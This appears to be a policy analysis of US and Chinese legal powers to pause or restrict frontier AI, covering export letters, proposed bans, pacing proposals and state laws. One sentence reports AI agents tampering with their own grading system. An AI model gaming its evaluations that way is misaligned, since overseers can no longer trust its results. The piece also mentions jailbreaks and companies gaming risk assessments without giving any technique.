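Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier companies, because no one knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. Companies could still train models out of public view, though some supporters of a pause might welcome the halt in releases.

### What an "is informed" letter is

The Export Administration Regulations list the goods, software and technology that need a license before they leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. BIS can also write privately to a single company to require a license for a particular export, even if the list does not require one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the requirement begins when BIS informs the company.

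BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It does not have to publish them or ask for comments first. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, did not have to approve the Anthropic letter either. BIS can therefore act very quickly, but the facts get little scrutiny before a letter takes effect. The public learned what the June letter said only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

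The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The same section sets out an interagency and public notice process for these controls. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what authority it had skipped it.

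The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In an analysis published by Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule unprecedented.

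### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

People use Fable 5 by sending questions over the internet to servers that Anthropic controls or rents and getting answers back. The model's weights stay on those servers, but the Commerce Department treated this use as an export of the model itself.

In US law, "export" covers more than shipping something abroad. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. A typical case is an engineer from India receiving secret chip designs in California. The dispute is over whether letting someone use a model "releases" the technology inside it.

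BIS had long taken the opposite view of similar services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on those opinions, which remain on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

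One of the government's two possible replies is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which requires asking it a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which is possible but laborious. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the running version as a deemed export. The comparison may understate the danger, since Anthropic complains that Chinese companies distill its models on a large scale. Still, distillation would justify blocking suspicious accounts or limiting how many questions each user can ask, but not requiring a license for a single question from a Canadian.

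The other reply is that a model's answers are themselves technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein says a model's explanation of how to build such a tool could arguably count as a controlled export. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their help with poems and spreadsheets. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

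A court nearly had to rule on whether the order was legal. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington after its programmers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the department's authority under the statute, and asked the court to strike it down and to suspend it in the meantime. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* notes that Anthropic was not a party. Anthropic, which needed the government's permission to sell its best product, publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

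Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, wanted a ruling because he feared that the government could do the same to another company such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. But Legion dropped its claims within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* left the legal question unresolved. The government can send another letter on the same theory, and if it again settles within three weeks, it may again avoid a ruling.

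### What the order left alone

The June letter controlled who could receive two finished models. It did not restrict training, so Anthropic could work on its next model throughout the 18 days. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI could develop and release models as before, and the letter could not bind Chinese companies.

Anthropic's research may have suffered slightly, because its foreign employees could not use the company's best models for two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that this could have kept some of the researchers Anthropic needed from fixing the problem that worried the government. The order also shows how export law could restrict training. Model weights are much easier to describe as controlled technology than a conversation with a chatbot is, so a letter covering an unfinished model's weights and code could bar foreign researchers from working on it, probably with a stronger legal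 basis than the June order had. Such a letter would slow down a company that depends heavily on foreign staff, but it would not halt a training run, because employees who are US citizens or permanent residents could continue the work.

The government would also have trouble detecting a violation. Customers notice when a public model goes offline, but a training run takes place inside data centers, where BIS has no inspectors stationed. In June the government learned of the jailbreak because of Amazon's research. Cloud providers could similarly help it detect training runs, since they know how much compute each customer uses, but the June letter did not require them to report that information.

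Critics can complain that any order binding only an American company gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Legion made a similar argument about its own competitors, saying that no company could regain ground lost during a suspension. The House members asked the department about openly downloadable models that had the same abilities and remained in unrestricted use.

The complaint is weak for this order. Eighteen days is less than a tenth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic did not have to stop training. Chinese companies also lost 18 days in which they might have distilled Fable 5. They could gain more from foreign customers' loss of trust than from the delay. A business abroad that saw an American model go offline in one evening has a good reason to prefer a Chinese model that it can download and keep.

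### The voluntary review of new models

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler process for examining new models. He had canceled an earlier signing in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a new model, but the final order allowed up to 30.

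AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order. The order directed several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

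The order gives no power to stop a training run. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for "the development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". The review can at most delay releases, and it covers only cyber capabilities. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) notes that many cheap open-weight models fall below the review's threshold for now.

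Section 3(c) did not protect Anthropic ten days later because its limit applies only to the section that creates the review. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

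The threat seems to have made the voluntary process nearly mandatory for releases. On June 26, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request, and it called such reviews unsustainable. In October, Conner (2026) described the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had still not published its rules.

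More than two dozen advocacy groups, from the consumer organization Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, had asked Trump in September to publish the rules. They warned in their letter (ARI, 2026) that priority access gives the government power to deny or restrict the public's access to new models, and that secret rules favor the large companies that know them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government use the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

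### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes how the law grew from a wartime measure into a general economic tool as presidents of both parties used it to subsidize industries under a widening definition of national defense. In June, Trump said he would consider using the law on AI companies but was not sure he would have to, according to TASS's *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ*.

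The act is poorly suited to halting AI development because its purpose is to get companies to produce more of what the government needs. The government could more plausibly stall a company's training run indirectly, by requiring data centers to put defense work first, if that work used enough compute. A court might then ask whether the military needed all those chips. The military might also use them to build its own AI, which would continue the race.

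The act could be more useful for detecting a breach. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that President Biden's administration invoked it to make AI companies report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, but a future president could try a similar requirement for large training runs. The act can also shield companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. That might help companies that want to slow down together, if officials accepted that a slower pace serves the nation's defense, though the current administration says the opposite.

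Emergency economic powers reach further into business but require a foreign connection. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department uses this law for sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. On paper, the law is therefore a more natural basis than export law for cutting off foreign users of an AI model.

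Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers it an even weaker one. The Berman Amendment, a limit Congress added to the emergency powers, prevents the president from restricting "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. An existing emergency order on communications technology, Executive Order 13873, was written to keep risky foreign products out of the United States, not to restrict American exports. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

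Using these powers to stop a training run would be harder still. If an American company trains a model in an American data center, there may be no foreign party for the government to block. The government could make the project less profitable by targeting foreign investors or customers, but it would need another law to forbid the training itself.

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic shows how much freedom courts may give the government when it cites national security. In September a divided appeals court upheld the decision to exclude Claude from the military's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The decision would probably encourage government lawyers defending another export letter. But choosing what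 the military buys is a much narrower power than controlling what a company may build, and the exclusion does not stop Anthropic from training models for other customers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures and will recommend better responses, including under the government's existing powers.

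The announcement does not give the Force power to issue orders to companies. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter includes considering whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. The Force cannot impose that requirement itself, and it has no authority of its own to halt a training run. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the plan for lacking authorization from Congress.

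Its leaders do have powers in their regular jobs. For example, Ferguson's agency can sue companies that deceive consumers, and Clayton can direct intelligence agencies to find out more about Chinese AI. The Force could help them act together, or recommend another export letter. But its first task is a report, due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Trump also told it to make sure America keeps leading the world in AI, and Clayton sees speed as a form of safety, saying "the risk of not being first is high."

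## Proposed and enacted US laws on frontier AI

No US law gives an official standing power to stop a company from training a frontier model. In June the Commerce Department had to stretch export law even to take two finished models offline. Several proposals in Washington would create such a power, but they differ on whether the trigger should be a fixed amount of compute, a failed safety test or an emergency. While Congress has debated, states have passed laws that mainly require companies to publish and report information. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override those laws.

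### The bill to outlaw superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence in their proposed ban before they introduced the bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which the best models of 2026 arguably do already. The later version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Regulators would still have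 to decide which domains count and how to measure performance in them. The second criterion is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely run an experiment to confirm that a system could destroy or disempower humanity.

The bill also bans "precursor characteristics," which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The clause on deception, read literally, could cover models that companies already run, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own grading system in July.

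The pause would be easier to enforce because it depends on a numerical threshold. The House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the new department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would reach it in about 29 days. A company would struggle to hide a project of that size from its cloud provider or electricity supplier.

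During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, which could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and had no Senate-confirmed director for two more years. But a president who disliked the pause could end it early by staffing the department quickly and having it issue weak rules.

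After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced model and get the department's approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit their intellectual property. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty executives could not treat as a business expense, as they might a fine.

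The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and to coordinate with allies and use export controls for the same purpose. The domestic pause would not depend on any agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to that.

Neither version of the bill left committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, despite endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

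Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even if every Democrat voted for it, which is unlikely, they would be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The bill therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind.

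### Narrower bills in Congress

A bipartisan bill with better prospects, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government halt AI development. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess these companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply would face civil or criminal penalties.

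The word "imminent" limits this power to emergencies. If a training run seemed likely to produce a dangerous model in eight months, the company would argue that the danger was not imminent. The president could also dismiss the official who makes the decision. The act could stop one reckless project, but it would be poorly suited to slowing an industry in which every company takes similar risks.

Other bills do not restrict training. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain ways to shut down their own systems. According to Congress Docket's summary, S. 2938 would prohibit companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A company worth a trillion dollars could afford that minimum, which comes to $365 million a year.

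### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposal of November 30 would go further than the FRONTIER Act without banning anything permanently. He wants Congress to write five requirements into law:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test every frontier model, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
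3. Every company admits the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September.
4. A new model may not help build its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. The pace of development depends on progress in safety.

The fifth principle contains the broadest power to stop. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Unlike under the FRONTIER Act, they would not need an emergency to do so. Amodei has not settled where the limits would lie, and limits set well above current models would not restrain anyone for years.

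The power to block under the second principle depends on tests that can find the danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulators do not know how to determine a model's future dangers, Common Dreams reported. They said judging models one by one would therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." thezvi also thinks a company could easily game the risk assessments. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept its own policy alongside it.

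Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but distrusts his company, Anthropic. He says Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says he will make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. To test this, Bullock has proposed that somebody write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

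### How a waiting period would slow a company down

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and each model does much of the research for the next. Without a wait, each model starts work on its successor the day it is finished. With a 60-day wait, the company must rely on the previous model for the first 60 of the 90 days.

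The delay depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did, the first 60 days yield only 50 days' worth of progress. The company needs another 40 days to finish, so the cycle takes 100 days instead of 90. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the first 60 days yield 30 days' worth of progress, and the cycle takes 120 days.

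| Length of wait | Cycle if the new model speeds research by 20% | Cycle if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 90 days | 90 days |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own trial) | 92 days | 97 days |
| 60 days | 100 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 135 days |

The wait therefore has little effect while AI adds modestly to research, but a much larger one as recursive self-improvement becomes stronger. The design makes sense if the main fear is runaway self-improvement. It does not reassure people who think AI is already advancing too fast. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today."

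During the wait, a company could also sell the new model, buy more chips, begin the next training run on schedule, and have its human researchers and older models improve its methods. Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law with the same exemption would need to define it carefully, because research that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building the next model.

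Anthropic counts its 14-day wait from the end of training, so a company under such a rule might use a nearly finished model to develop its successor and delay declaring the model complete. Regulators would need to see the company's internal records to catch this, which is one reason the embedded evaluators matter to the plan. They could also extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). If they could extend it indefinitely, the wait would effectively be a ban on using that model for AI research, but the company could still train others.

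### What the state laws allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a company from training a dangerous model if the company follows its framework and reports everything on time.

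California had considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that prohibited releasing models with such a risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final law takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

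Two other California bills cover the certification and auditing of AI. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Amodei rejects that exchange and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with safety law. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency. A bad audit report can embarrass a company and help a plaintiff, but neither bill would have required the company to stop training because of one.

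Reporting is still useful for slowing the race, because an agency with the power to halt AI development would need to know about accidents quickly. SB 53 gives California a way to learn of them, and a state could add the power to halt later. California has an unusually good chance of making that power effective because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, though a company might move its training runs to data centers elsewhere and challenge the law in court.

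### The push to override the states

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. The technology industry wants Congress to use this power to create a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed that December, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

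Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws by himself. An executive order does not repeal a statute, but lawsuits can pressure a state before a court rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

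In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House (2026) opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI, which would rule out the department that Sanders and Casar want. It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. If Congress adopted both proposals, neither the states nor a new federal regulator could order a pause.

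The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise on whether federal law should override state AI laws. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Amodei also wants federal rules to set a minimum.

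Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, counters that differing state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The cost to small businesses is also a weak objection to laws like SB 53, whose main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes even temporary pre-emption, telling a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

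### Ban, pace or keep racing

Trump has supported some guardrails but has consistently opposed binding limits on development. His March framework calls for protections for children and for security agencies to be able to understand frontier models, and in September he signed the voluntary accord with the companies. On September 14 he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Eight days later he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and that whoever wins the race for it "wins".

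People who want a ban do not believe companies can approach superintelligence carefully. Sanders says that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than ease off the gas. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can reliably test for future dangers, waiting for a failed test is reckless. But the ban would then be hard to enforce, because applying its definition of superintelligence also requires judging what a model can do. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill avoids that problem by using a compute threshold, so it is easier to defend than the permanent prohibition.

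Those who prefer pacing, including Amodei, believe that careful developers can make the risks very small without giving up the benefits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about the officials who would hold the power to switch it off. He also expects large companies to write rules that shut out smaller ones. The high compute thresholds in these bills would protect most startups, but not a small company trying to reach the frontier.

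The objection about China applies to both camps, but much more strongly to one than the other. If China keeps its current pace and trails by seven months, the average lag Epoch AI found, the time it needs to catch up depends on how much American companies slow down. Under a 60-day wait, with each new model speeding research by 20%, American companies would lose 10 days in every 100, and China would need almost six years to catch up. If each model doubled the speed of research and the wait were 90 days, China would catch up in about 21 months. Under a complete pause, it would catch up in seven months. China would probably take longer in all three cases, because its developers learn so much from American models.

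Amodei would also tighten export controls to preserve the US lead while American companies slow down. Sanders trusts diplomacy more and cites Ronald Reagan, who signed a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987. That treaty relied on inspectors who could count missiles at known sites, but the United States and China have no comparable arrangement for AI training runs.

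## The Chinese state's power over its own AI companies

People who warn that China would catch up during an American pause assume that Beijing would let its own companies keep going. The Chinese and American governments are the only ones that could stop several frontier AI companies on their own territory. The Chinese government already decides which AI services the public may use, and it influences which chips companies buy, where they build data centers and whether they can sell shares. No published Chinese rule limits the capability of the models companies may train. China's leaders could probably impose such a limit faster than an American president could, but they have shown no sign of wanting to.

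### Approval for public AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, supervises a registry of algorithms and what Werbach calls chatbot licensing assessments. Both apply to services for the public. Under rules from 2023, a company must assess the security of its AI service and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as most chatbots could.

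A 2024 technical standard explains how to do the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The company then submits its results to the CAC, which can run its own tests. These tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users, especially about politics, and would reveal little about whether a model could break into a network or help build its successor.

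The assessment therefore governs release. It affects training only by restricting data, since the standard requires companies to reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It doesn't limit compute, and the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public. Without registering anything, a Chinese company could train a model well beyond today's best and use it internally to automate AI research, the use that worries Amodei most.

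A company that was refused approval would still lose its Chinese consumers. Video game studios lost revenue in a similar way when regulators approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022, but they could keep developing games. A freeze on new chatbots wouldn't stop development either, and developers could still release open weights unless Beijing banned that too.

### The rules on human-like AI

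In July 2026, Beijing showed that it can quickly get large AI companies to withdraw a product. The CAC and four other departments had published rules in April for AI services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They require safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for children and the elderly, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Customer-service bots are exempt.

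On July 4, eleven days before the rules took effect, Alibaba and ByteDance told users that they would shut down their features for creating and chatting with AI characters, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) reports that Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June and that the rules do not apply to workplace AI agents. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies blamed uncertainty about the new rules. The rules regulate these services rather than banning them, so the companies seem to have gone further than the law required.

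Millions of users had built relationships with these characters, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, and many were angry about losing them. Just Security also notes that the rules target emotional dependence itself, even if the chatbot says nothing harmful. Beijing is evidently willing to take away a popular product because of a risk it considers serious. But the companies gave up one feature and kept their main assistants, a much smaller loss than stopping work on their next models would be.

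More rules of this kind are likely. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao lists two other regulatory developments in July, on AI ethics and on agents, and sees a shift from broad principles toward detailed requirements based on risk. Such requirements could eventually extend to training, but the rules on human-like AI govern only how people use finished models.

### Chips, electricity, money and the party

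The state can influence training more directly by controlling access to chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese chips. The government issued both instructions as guidance rather than published law. They were meant to build up China's chipmakers, but officials could use similar guidance to limit how many chips a company uses in a single training run. American export controls have already made those chips scarce.

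Large data centers also need official approval for their energy use, and since 2022 a national plan has steered them toward eight regional hubs. Officials could therefore block a huge new cluster before construction. Stopping a training run in an existing data center would be harder, because many of the chips used for training can also run finished models for customers, and inspectors would have to find out which the chips were doing. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, where Beijing controls neither the buildings nor the electricity, though it could still give orders to the parent company.

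The state's control over finance works more slowly. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. They could also block a share sale by an AI startup that needed money for its next model, and state-backed funds that own part of startups such as Zhipu could refuse to invest more. These measures would have little effect on ByteDance, which can pay for training out of its profits.

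The Communist Party can also act from inside a company. The party's constitution calls for a party organization wherever at least three members work. A state-backed investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Party members or a director appointed this way could pass on an order to stop training and report a company that ignored it. But to report it, they would have to know what the AI researchers were doing, and a director of a subsidiary that runs news and video apps might not.

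There is no public record of Beijing using any of these powers to slow AI. The closest precedent may be its ban on Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, uses a lot of electricity and specialized chips. China ordered miners to shut down in 2021, and by July its recorded share of the world's mining had fallen to zero. Researchers at Cambridge University found that the share was back to about a fifth by January 2022 because miners were operating in secret. Frontier training would be easier to police because it usually needs thousands of chips working closely together, while miners can use small, scattered sites. China also has only about six leading AI companies. Still, the miners' return suggests that even a powerful state has to keep inspecting, particularly if local officials want to keep the investment.

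An order from Beijing to stop would face few legal obstacles. Legion LegalTech could ask an American court to suspend the June export order, but a Chinese company would have little chance of winning a similar case against the central government. Beijing therefore comes closer than Washington to meeting the tests of authority and enforcement at home.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him calling for "open and inclusive" development. The state-backed newspaper Global Times more bluntly accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance,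 according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

That reaction is unsurprising, because Amodei's plan was meant to keep China behind the United States. Guo's answer is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to an equal limit on both countries, which nobody had formally offered.

Chinese officials acknowledge some of the same dangers. In a July speech, Xi called for greater awareness of AI's risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, an apparent reference to American export controls. The CAC's updated safety framework warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and says regulators should watch for progress that goes beyond human control. Even the Global Times editorial cited the danger of losing control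 of AI as a reason to include China in global research.

These warnings have not led to support for slowing AI development. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not called for slowing down for safety reasons, whereas several of their American counterparts have. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg says China's leaders treat safety at home and competition abroad as separate matters. They apply strict rules to domestic services but are not yet inclined to accept outside limits on development. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability. Censorship and registration can address these dangers without slowing research.

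Beijing's main economic plan for AI, the "AI+" plan of August 2025, also calls for speed. It aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products, public services and government, with a target of more than 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan describes AI as "a powerful engine of economic development" (quoted in Werbach). China's core AI industries were already worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A leader who ordered a long pause would give up some of this growth.

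### Superintelligence or wide use

Analysts disagree about China's goals for AI. Some believe its leaders mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and that superintelligence is largely an American preoccupation. Others believe China is trying to build superintelligence first, or soon will be.

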